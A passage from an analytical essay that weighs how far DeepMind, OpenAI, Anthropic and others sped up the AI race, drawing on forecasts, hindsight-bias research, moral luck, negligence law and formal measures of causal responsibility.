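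This limit assumes that OpenAI would have made GPT-4 as easy for the public to try as ChatGPT. If it had sold the model only to programmers, as it first did with GPT-3, most people might have underestimated language models for longer.

### Whether early releases compound

One objection to the 104-day limit is that an early release has further effects. In another forum discussion in 2023, a commenter argued that releasing a product some months early brings AGI forward by at least that many months. The release leads to earlier investment, demand for chips and arrival of new researchers, and better AI then helps build the next AI.

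The person he was arguing with replied that all these things were going to happen before AGI anyway, so if each happened three months early, AGI would arrive three months early rather than six. He also thought that established companies had enough money to work at close to full speed in the months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, regardless of the excitement. The investment that followed depended partly on what the models could do, which an early release did not change.

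The reply is right if the launch only moved later events forward. A three-month head start can bring AGI more than three months closer only if something also makes progress permanently faster. Suppose AGI was ten years away and the launch permanently raised the growth rate of inputs by a twentieth. The same growth would then take about nine and a half years, bringing AGI almost six months closer. A burst of hiring that ended once Google had caught up would not have this effect, but a few extra competitors conceivably could if each one's spending keeps pushing the others to spend more.

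Habryka worried about the extra competitors in any case, because he regarded Microsoft and Google as much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed to AI. A shift of only a few weeks could therefore come with a large loss of caution, which none of these estimates measures.

### Spending since 2023

Later revenue and investment far exceed $10 billion (Anthropic's annual revenue alone is now more than six times that), but they don't show that Habryka's guess was too low, because ChatGPT's launch may not have caused them. Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI could match his whole figure, but the two companies had been negotiating it since before the launch. Later investors had also seen GPT-4 and coding agents, and might have invested as much if ChatGPT had never existed.

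Rapid growth in spending also makes any single early sum less important. If progress depends on all the money spent so far, and annual spending has reached $1 trillion by the time AGI is close, an extra $10 billion spent in 2023 brings AGI forward by a hundredth of a year, or about four days. This fits Christiano's estimate of less than a week for a rise that lasts one year. The launch could have had a much larger effect only if it also raised spending in every later year, which is possible but hard to separate from the effect of better models.

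### Estimates for other decisions

Other people have guessed at the effect of particular people and companies. The figures range from a few days to several years.

| What sped things up | Estimate | Who made it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano | He sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent |
| Anthropic's existence, up to mid-2023 | 3–5 months | A forum commenter | ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably came out earlier because of it |
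| OpenAI's existence | At least a few years | Remmelt Ellen | Nobody else was prepared to train language models on that scale |
| OpenAI's decisions to build GPT-3 and use RLHF | 3–7 years | A second forum commenter | Few organisations could have tried either, and fewer would have |

Christiano called his figure a wild guess, but it is at least consistent, since three-tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. He thought he was probably among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. If he was right about his rank, even the people who did most may each have moved the date by only weeks. But he was judging his own work, and he believes that individuals generally make little difference to when a technology arrives.

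The estimate for Anthropic depends on the claim that OpenAI hurried because it feared Anthropic's chatbot. There is some evidence for this, but it suggests that ChatGPT launched a few months earlier at most. The commenter then assumed that this brought AGI forward by the same amount, which his opponent called "a big leap". The estimate also overlaps with the one for ChatGPT, because Anthropic's supposed effect came mostly through OpenAI launching its products earlier.

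Both estimates in years, from Ellen and the second commenter, are of how much later something like ChatGPT would have appeared without OpenAI, not how much later AGI would arrive. If later developers could have moved faster by using cheaper chips and knowledge from other fields, a five-year delay in the first popular chatbot might have delayed AGI by only one or two years. Ellen also argues that without the rapid work on GPT-2, Microsoft might never have invested its first $1 billion, and OpenAI might have run out of computing power. That is plausible, since the enlarged GPT-2 helped win over Bill Gates, but it makes his estimate depend on several uncertain events in a row.

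### The compute overhang

The largest estimates assume that AI would have developed at its usual speed after a late start, but according to the compute overhang argument, it would have developed faster. Chips keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training large language models, so a developer who starts late can use all the improvement at once. If the price of computing halves every two years, someone who starts five years late pays less than a fifth as much for the same training run, and could pass through several generations of models quickly.

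This is why Christiano said that avoiding RLHF might only postpone progress. People would have underestimated the models and spent less on them until they noticed their mistake. He would much rather the first AI able to transform the world came from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, presumably because a company that has spent only $1 billion can still scale up far and fast. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

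A 2023 forum discussion considered the overall influence of people worried about AI, including their part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One commenter thought these people had brought AGI forward by about five years. Another doubted that even a ten-year head start would have moved the date of AGI by as much as four years, arguing that the video game market would still have funded better graphics chips and that someone with a cheap, powerful chip would eventually have tried a larger neural network.

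The commenter who gave the figure of 3–7 years for OpenAI explained the disagreement with two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In the first, AGI arrives as soon as computing is cheap enough, so OpenAI's releases cannot change the date, and they do some good by letting safety researchers study weaker systems earlier. In the second, computing is plentiful and AGI depends on people having new ideas and trying expensive experiments, so every experiment that OpenAI did early brought AGI closer. He thought the real world was more like the second.

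Someone replied that an earlier date might not have set safety researchers back much, because much of their work before large language models assumed a very different kind of AI. On this view, the useful time for research starts when language models appear, so an act that brings both language models and AGI forward by three years doesn't shorten it. This is a fair point about safety research, but not about governments, which could have used three more years to prepare, whatever kind of AI was coming.

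The overhang argument is strongest for short delays, when the chips already exist and a developer only has to decide to use them. It is weaker for long delays, because the supply of AI chips depends on demand. Without ChatGPT and its successors, companies would have ordered fewer chips and built fewer data centres, and even a well-funded late starter would have had to wait for both. So an overhang probably cancels part of a delay. Christiano's "most" is a judgement that he didn't support with a calculation.

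### How replaceable inventors are

Christiano told Habryka that they persistently disagreed about technology in general. Christiano thinks underlying conditions, such as cheaper chips, largely determine when advances happen, while Habryka sees more room for chance and individual choices. Historians and sociologists have argued about this for a century, often by studying inventions that several people made separately at about the same time.

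Many discoveries and inventions have been made independently by more than one person at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025). Kelly (2010) describes a later collection of 1,546. Merton concluded that simultaneous discovery was the rule. As Brooke explains Merton's view, when a discovery has only one discoverer, somebody else would usually have made it if the first person had not.

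Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often independent discovery happens, which long lists of examples don't show. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Later researchers found that 2.9% of newly worked-out protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was far lower among American patents. From 1998 to 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million patents.

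If somebody else has a 2–3% chance each year of making a missed discovery, it will more likely than not still be unmade after twenty years. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical one. Clancy therefore also considers a 10% annual chance for an important idea, which leaves only a 12% chance that it is still undiscovered after twenty years.

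Even this is much slower than defenders of AI companies usually assume. If the chance that somebody else makes the discovery is 10% a year, it takes between six and seven years for the cumulative chance to reach 50%. To reach 50% within six months, the annual chance has to be 75%. "Someone would have done it eventually" is therefore a much weaker defence than "someone would have done it within months", and a company that makes the second claim needs evidence that particular rivals were close.

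There is good evidence that another company would soon have released something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not, because Anthropic and Google already had their own chatbots. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are the ones whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people work on them. Using a whole supercomputer to train one language model was partly such an idea in 2019, though Microsoft was also making its language models much bigger.

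Twentieth-century inventions give a rough idea of how long an opportunity can go unused. (Roughly) Daily quotes a study in which Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined 60 inventions made between 1900 and 1970. Three-quarters appeared within ten years of the date they became straightforward to make. Potter used an AI model to estimate those dates, so the figures are approximate. They suggest that a delay of several years would not have been unusual, even for a major invention already within reach.

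Rivals who cannot see each other's work may take longer still to arrive at similar ideas. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely stopped citing each other, and their research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, although Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems like it. AI laboratories, by contrast, hire one another's staff, read many of the same papers and can try out one another's products, so they should usually arrive at similar ideas much sooner.

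AI laboratories usually match an advance within months of learning that it works, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's reasoning model. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that the ChatGPT launch moved the date by weeks or a few months, since several companies already had the technology. OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3 could have had a larger effect, because no one had yet shown that so large a model was worth the money. Without it, a delay of a year or two is plausible. A delay of seven years is harder to believe, because Google, which invented the transformer and had far more computing power than OpenAI, would have had to pass up the opportunity until 2027.

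## What could have been foreseen, and hindsight bias

Someone who sped up the AI race deserves blame for it only if a reasonable person in the same position could have expected that result. Everyone who now judges the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI knows that a race followed. Psychologists have spent fifty years measuring how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement.

### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

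In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave about 370 students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible endings. One group estimated the chance of each ending from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence giving the outcome. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four were false.

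Students who had read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of beating the Gurkhas, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Across all the accounts, believing that an ending had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and the increase was larger for endings that had seemed less likely. The belief also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats than students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

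In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who didn't know. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who hadn't been told the ending, had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. Roese and Vohs (2012) add in their review, *Hindsight Bias*, that people tend to remember becoming confident earlier than they did. This is a reason to doubt critics who now say they saw the race coming in 2015, and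 to treat Hassabis's memory of having long feared one with some caution. OpenAI's employees remember being surprised by ChatGPT's success, which is slightly more believable because hindsight bias would have pushed them toward remembering that they expected it.

Hindsight bias is usually modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people without that knowledge would. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* (1991) and called the effect small.

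Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 people and an effect size of 0.60. It also lists two failures, which may describe the same data. One of them, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight among 431 Brazilians. The studies suggest that the bias is real but too small to explain away a well-documented warning.

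Outcomes distort judgement even when everyone knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a man of 55 with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students asked said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

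In another of their experiments, a man chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice more highly if they learned that the gamble would have lost. Nobody can learn how AI would have developed without OpenAI, so its critics can compare the present race with an imagined world in which AI developed calmly.

The original sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the operation story with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on the outcome, whether the patient or the doctor had made the decision. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64.

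Baron and Hershey allow one proper use of outcomes, which is to treat a bad result as some evidence of a bad decision when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew. This applies where the AI companies' records are missing or redacted, but much less to OpenAI's founding, because the emails survive. Nobody yet knows how advanced AI will turn out, so the bias could also come to favour the companies. If AI cures cancer, for example, people will probably judge OpenAI's founders too kindly.

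### Whether a warning about the bias helps

Telling people about hindsight bias usually does little to reduce it. In 1977, Fischhoff told people about the bias and urged them to avoid it, but this made no difference. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in those that didn't.

Telling people to disregard an outcome sometimes reduces hindsight bias. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked people to estimate the risk that a young man who had killed his mother would offend again. Psychology students who knew that he had later committed a violent crime rated the risk higher than those who did not. Telling students to disregard the later crime, because nobody could have known about it at the time, removed most of the effect, but each group had fewer than 20 students.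 Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, also found that people who knew an outcome lowered their estimates when asked to judge as if they did not yet know it.

Roese and Vohs recommend thinking of reasons events might have gone differently. One or two good reasons are better than a long list, because people who struggle to fill a list may conclude that nothing else could have happened.

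OpenAI could have run out of money in 2018, as Musk predicted, or ChatGPT could have failed, as Meta's Galactica did. In either case, hardly anyone would now call OpenAI's founding an obvious mistake, even though its founders would have known the same things in 2015.

### Moral luck

Even a judge with no hindsight bias would have to decide whether results should affect blame. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel imagined two drunk drivers who both swerve onto the pavement. One kills a pedestrian, while the other hits nobody because nobody is there. Most people blame the first driver more, yet most also believe that people deserve blame only for what they can control. Nagel thought both convictions were too deeply held to give up. He also argued that a political leader taking a great risk may have no option that will be beyond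 reproach however things turn out. One of his examples was Neville Chamberlain signing the Munich agreement with Hitler.

Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the tropics. Only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, and he can't know when he leaves whether he will succeed. Even if he succeeds, his family may still have a grievance. The founders of AI companies took a similar gamble with many more people's lives at stake.

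Other philosophers think luck should make no difference to how much blame someone deserves. Norvin Richards (1986) argued that results seem to matter because they are often our best evidence of how careless someone was. Michael Zimmerman (2002) argued that Nagel's drivers are equally blameworthy, but that one is to blame for more things, including a death.

Zimmerman's distinction applies to the AI race. Vicarious, the San Francisco company that Musk invested in, started in 2010, the same year as DeepMind, and also wanted to build human-level AI. It never came close, and almost nobody blames it for the race. If its founders knew as much as DeepMind's and took as few precautions, they were no better as people, but DeepMind's founders have more to answer for.

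People can also owe something for harm they were not to blame for. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. By the same reasoning, once OpenAI's leaders saw ChatGPT's effect on Google, they had more reason than anyone to try to limit that effect.

### What courts mean by a foreseeable harm

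Courts in English-speaking countries generally ask whether someone who acted carelessly could have expected the kind of harm that occurred. The person need not have been able to predict exactly how the harm would happen or how large it would be.

The leading case began in 1951, when the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled oil in Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding ignited the oil, and the fire burned a wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council, then Australia's highest court of appeal, ruled that those in charge of the ship did not have to pay for the fire. They could have expected the oil to foul the wharf, but on the evidence presented they could not have known that it would burn on water. In Edinburgh, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable in 1963 because anyone could have expected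 a lamp to burn a child, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In 1962 an English court made an employer pay for a worker's death from cancer that had developed from a small burn on his lip.

Under this approach, OpenAI's founders could not excuse themselves by saying they never expected companies to spend a trillion dollars on chips and data centres. Sutskever's 2017 estimate of the cost of the hardware needed for AGI was less than a hundredth of that. But the founders did expect to compete with Google, and the relevant kind of harm is competitors hurrying because of one another.

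Moral blame should depend somewhat more than legal liability does on whether the size of the harm was foreseeable. Courts have to decide who pays for a loss, and it seems fairer to charge the careless person than the victim. Assigning moral blame doesn't require deciding who pays, so it makes sense to ask what range of harm the founders had reason to consider. They thought AGI could be the most powerful technology in history, so they had reason to expect enormous spending on it, though perhaps not a particular figure.

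The ChatGPT launch looks more like the *Wagon Mound* case. OpenAI was worried about false or abusive answers, and there is little sign that it expected Google to panic. But the owners of two damaged ships later sued over the same fire and won. They had better evidence, and in 1966 the Privy Council found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire and had no good reason to take it, since preventing it would have cost nothing. OpenAI could also have reduced the risk easily, by discussing the launch with its board or starting with a waiting list, as it had for GPT-3.

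Judges and juries suffer from hindsight bias too. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should have paid for precautions against a flood. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 24% said yes. Among those who knew that a flood had happened, 57% said yes, as did 56% of those who were also warned about hindsight bias. According to a passage that Roese and Vohs quote, the American Law Institute tells courts to watch for the bias but notes that some scholars think negligence law can tolerate it.

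### Forecasts made before the acts

Predictions written down beforehand are the safest way to judge what someone could have expected. Shane Legg published his on his blog at the end of 2009, months before he helped found DeepMind. He thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and the mean of his forecast was 2028. In his 2011 LessWrong interview, he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. DeepMind's founders therefore could not say that AGI had seemed too distant to worry about.

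Most AI researchers expected much slower progress. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. They also expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, which ChatGPT could arguably do three years early. A similar survey of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 again gave a date of about 2060. In autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, another survey gave 2047.

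Professional forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In August 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid a group of them to predict what percentage of a set of competition mathematics problems the best AI would solve by June 2022. They expected about 13%, but the actual figure was 50%.

These forecasts excuse people for failing to predict how quickly AI improved, but not for failing to predict that rivals would respond, since a company can provoke a competitor even when AGI is far away. OpenAI's founders also disagreed with most researchers, and Musk's 2016 estimate of DeepMind's chances implied that there was little time left.

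Some evidence before November 2022 suggested that people would want a chatbot. Microsoft had claimed hundreds of millions of users for XiaoIce, a chatbot popular in China. OpenAI had announced in September 2022 that more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2, and in October Jasper, a company that used GPT-3 to write marketing copy, was valued at $1.5 billion. Given this evidence, the highest bet by OpenAI staff on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, 100,000, looks low. But people had been able to use GPT-3 in conversation for two years without much public excitement, so a modest guess was not foolish.

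### What each actor had been warned about

In fairness, a warning should count against people only if it came before they acted. Scott Alexander's essay on OpenAI's openness doesn't count as a warning against founding the company, because he published it six days after the launch.

Two less famous warnings show that some dangers of an AI race were foreseen. In 2009 Carl Shulman, who worked with Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, presented a paper warning that states racing to build superintelligent machines might take greater risks. In July 2019 Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, with the law professor Gillian Hadfield, argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety.

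| Case | Date | Most explicit earlier warning | What the actor is known to have expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founding | 2010 | Shulman's paper (2009) | AGI around 2025–2028, and serious danger from it (Legg) |
| DeepMind's sale | January 2014 | The race model by Armstrong and colleagues (2013) | Possible misuse by Google, hence the ethics board |
| OpenAI's founding | December 2015 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | A contest with Google |
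| OpenAI's deal with Microsoft | July 2019 | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A possible late race with too little time for safety |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) | Similar models from others, and time for safety from having a lead (Amodei) |
| Anthropic's founding | 2021 | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Steady improvement with more computing power |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | At most 100,000 users in the first week (staff bets) |
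| Microsoft's new Bing | February 2023 | Reports of Google's "code red" (2022) | A response from Google, which Nadella wanted |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Bostrom on openness (2017) | Faster development of language models |
| Aschenbrenner's essay | June 2024 | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) | A race that China would join |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Calls in Washington for an AGI "Manhattan Project" (2024) | Only a temporary advantage from secrecy (Liang) |

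The warning for DeepMind's founding is the weakest, because Shulman was writing about governments and there is no evidence that the founders had read him. But Altman had publicly recommended Bostrom's book before he proposed OpenAI. Microsoft's case is the clearest, because Nadella openly wanted the response he got. None of the warnings listed for ChatGPT or R1 predicted what a particular product would do.

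### Whether writing about the danger rules out an excuse

Critics often argue that people who wrote about the dangers of a race can't plead ignorance of them. They are right about the general danger. Many American criminal codes distinguish negligent people, who should have noticed a serious risk, from reckless people, who noticed it and took it without a good enough reason. OpenAI's leaders had noticed the risk by 2018, as their Charter shows, so they were reckless unless they had a good enough reason for taking it.

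But someone can know that races are dangerous without knowing that a particular act will intensify one. A doctor who has written about drug allergies is not reckless every time a patient reacts to a common medicine, but she is if the patient's notes mentioned the allergy. The Charter is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the effect of raising billions of dollars to keep up with Google, and weaker evidence that it could have foreseen the effect of releasing a chatbot that its own staff expected few people to use.

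Using such documents only as evidence against the companies that wrote them would also reward companies for writing nothing down. Meta published no comparable promise about races, but its leaders could read the same books as OpenAI's, so they should have to meet the same standard of what a reasonable person would have expected.

### Choosing the right warning afterwards

A better defence is that in any large collection of warnings, some will look right afterwards. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied why the United States failed to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the attack, American officers had to pick out the true signals from many that pointed elsewhere.

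If 20 people each make a different prediction about AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A successful prediction quoted on its own is therefore weak evidence of foresight. The failed predictions have to count too, and there have been many about AI. OpenAI wrongly feared that people would use GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation, and Musk wrongly claimed that the company had no chance against Google.

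Even Alexander's essay was only partly right. He feared that careless developers would copy OpenAI's published work, but OpenAI became more secretive and sped up the race with a popular product. People who cite the essay as proof that OpenAI had been warned about the present race remember it as more accurate than it was.

Companies usually react when a competitor hires their staff or threatens their main product, so the expectation that rivals would respond doesn't depend on any one lucky prediction. OpenAI's founders expected such a reaction when they raised salaries to fend off DeepMind.

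## How the cases compare and how blame can be divided

Many of the people accused of starting or intensifying the AI race could have foreseen that rivals would respond. But each contributed only part of the result, and there is no agreed way to divide responsibility for it. Methods from law, computer science and economics give different answers even in a simple case.

### Three laboratories and four measures

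In a simplified example, there are three laboratories (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and any two of them are enough for a race. Their different sizes and founding dates are left out for now.

Under the but-for test, none of the three caused the race, because if any one had never existed, the other two would still have raced. This is another case of overdetermination, and the test leaves the race without a cause.

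The NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test avoids this problem. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) credits the idea to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and its detailed development to the law professor Richard Wright. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without the act. DeepMind and OpenAI together are enough for a race and OpenAI alone is not, so DeepMind is a cause. By the same reasoning, so are OpenAI and Anthropic.

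The NESS test identifies everyone who played a part, but it doesn't rank them. Halpern also complains that it doesn't define "enough". In an example he takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking poisoned tea seems enough to kill someone, so Claire appears to be a cause of a death that David alone caused. Wright answers that the poison is enough only if Pamela is alive when it takes effect, but Halpern doesn't see how that follows from the test itself. The same problem arises with Claude. It might have alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT did, but Google had already been alarmed for three months when Anthropic released it in March 2023. A careless user of the NESS test could still count Claude as a cause of Google's alarm.

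*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, treats responsibility as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch before the result depended on any remaining supporter's vote, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, the result already depends on each supporter's vote, so each supporter's degree is 1. With three laboratories, one would have to disappear before the race depended on each of the other two, so each laboratory's degree is 1/2.

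This number measures how close someone came to being decisive. It is not a share of the total, which is why the three halves can add up to 1.5. Halpern calls the formula naive and suggests that 1/2^k might sometimes fit people's intuitions better.

The Shapley value divides all of the responsibility for the race among the laboratories. To calculate it, one lists every order in which the laboratories could have arrived and, for each order, assigns responsibility to the laboratory whose arrival starts the race. Three laboratories can arrive in six orders, and the race always starts with the second arrival. Each laboratory comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 of the responsibility.

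That division is fair if the laboratories are interchangeable, but only one of those six orders happened, with DeepMind first, OpenAI second and Anthropic third. Someone who cares only about the actual order could blame OpenAI for the whole race.

The results also depend on how many laboratories there are:

| Measure, for each laboratory | Two laboratories | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | A cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
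| NESS test | A cause | A cause | A cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |

By the last two measures, OpenAI's responsibility fell when Anthropic entered the race, although Amodei's departure five years later did not make what OpenAI's founders did in 2015 any less harmful. American courts often refuse to reduce responsibility in this way. As Chockler and Halpern note, if two people's rocks together smash a $100 bottle and one of them has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

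Races also vary in speed. Suppose any two laboratories would bring AGI forward by 12 months, and all three by 15. Removing one would delay AGI by three months, so the but-for test assigns three months to each laboratory, or nine in total. It assigns the other six to no one, which is a small example of Thompson's problem of many hands. The Shapley value assigns five months to each laboratory, which accounts for all 15.

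All these results depend on which laboratories one counts. If Google Brain and Facebook's laboratory were already racing in 2013, OpenAI joined the race rather than started it. Halpern thinks it is an advantage of his approach that people have to argue about which model describes the world best, and most of the disagreement in this case is about that choice.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected given what they knew beforehand. Suppose OpenAI's founders thought there was a 50% chance that DeepMind would otherwise have no rival and a 50% chance that one other rival would appear anyway. Their degree of responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so their degree of blame is the average, 0.75. People who persuade themselves that a rival is inevitable lower their own degree of blame. That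 is a good reason to base the calculation on what the founders should have believed, which the definition also allows.

Even this number does not measure moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he acted wrongly requires knowing what else he could have done. The numbers would also be the same if the race turned out well, but they would then measure credit.

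### When someone else's choice comes in between

The four measures treat a person's decision like any other event, but many lawyers don't. Hart and Honoré imagine a smoker who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest, and the bracken catches fire. Just as the fire is dying, a passer-by deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. In their view, only the passer-by caused the forest fire, because his free choice broke the chain of causation. Chockler and Halpern think whether the smoker is also a cause depends on what the passer-by would have done without the smoker's fire. If he would have started a fire anyway, the smoker is not a cause. If he acted only because he saw the smoker's fire, both are causes, and the smoker's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

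On Hart and Honoré's view, DeepMind's founders would not be responsible for OpenAI, because OpenAI's founders planned it for months and acted freely. But Altman's motive came partly from DeepMind and its owner, since he proposed OpenAI so that someone other than Google would reach AGI first. Musk is more like someone who would have acted anyway.

Altman and Brockman are no less to blame because of the decisions made in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT, since they helped make them. Musk is somewhat less to blame because he left the board before the Microsoft investment, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, though he had urged the others to find billions of dollars. DeepMind had little to do with ChatGPT's launch, which was reportedly prompted by the failure of OpenAI's expert chatbots and by rumours about Anthropic.

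Google's managers also chose freely how to respond to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the reason they responded, and much of what they did was ordinary business. Defending a company's main product is not bad enough to break the causal chain. Google's decision to accept more risk comes closer to breaking it, and Google is responsible for that decision whatever OpenAI did. DeepMind's founders therefore share responsibility for OpenAI's existence, but have very little for Google's emergency twelve years after they started their company.

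More generally, another person's free choice doesn't excuse someone who knew it was coming. For example, two bus drivers compete for passengers on the same road. One starts leaving stops early, knowing that his rival will speed up to catch him, and the rival hits a cyclist. The rival could have driven slowly and deserves most of the blame, but the driver who left early is also partly to blame because he knew how his rival would respond.

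Blame also depends on whether someone had a good reason to act, not only on whether they could predict the response. A woman who reports a violent neighbour to the police may know that he will retaliate, but she doesn't share the blame if he does, because she had a good reason to report him. The bus driver had no good reason to leave early, and Nadella's wish to make Google dance looks like a similarly poor reason. OpenAI's search for billions of dollars is harder to judge, because its leaders had a serious purpose but also other ways to pursue it. The ChatGPT launch is easier to excuse, since OpenAI's staff expected little response.

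### Good aims and foreseeable effects

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they wanted AI to be safe, and they all added to the competition. Amodei comes close to admitting this about Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that his "race to the top" works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

As an example of how Anthropic influences its rivals, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can have this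 good influence without being in the lead. If so, Anthropic needs a stronger reason for staying at the frontier than the example it sets.

A good aim should reduce blame somewhat, since it makes a company more likely to give something up for safety, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude. But people who act to prevent a danger have a special reason to check whether they are adding to it. If they are, they have failed by their own standard, while a company seeking profit can speed up the race and still succeed by its own.

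The excuse also gets weaker each time someone uses it. In 2010 Hassabis had no earlier AGI company to learn from. OpenAI's founders had seen Google buy DeepMind. Anthropic's founders had also watched OpenAI, which was supposed to be the safer alternative, become a commercial business, so they had the most evidence that another safety-minded laboratory might make the competition worse.

Nadella and Zuckerberg wanted profit, which isn't wrong in itself, and there is little sign that either thought he was risking a catastrophe. In that respect they were less reckless than OpenAI's leaders, who had described the danger in their Charter. But they had less justification for the risk, because a larger share of the search market is not worth even a small chance of catastrophe.

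Protecting a democracy from a hostile state is a much more serious aim than profit. But people who wanted the United States to race China, such as Aschenbrenner, can't call the race a side effect, because racing was their plan. The same is partly true of OpenAI's founders, who meant to compete with Google from the start, although they did not want the competition to be dangerous. The race was a side effect for Hassabis, who hoped to have no rivals.

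### The eight cases side by side

Intention, warning and replaceability all affect blame, and so does how far the act can be undone. Someone who isn't sure what an act will do should be more careful if its effects are permanent.

| Case | Main intention | Warning available | How soon others would have done it | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
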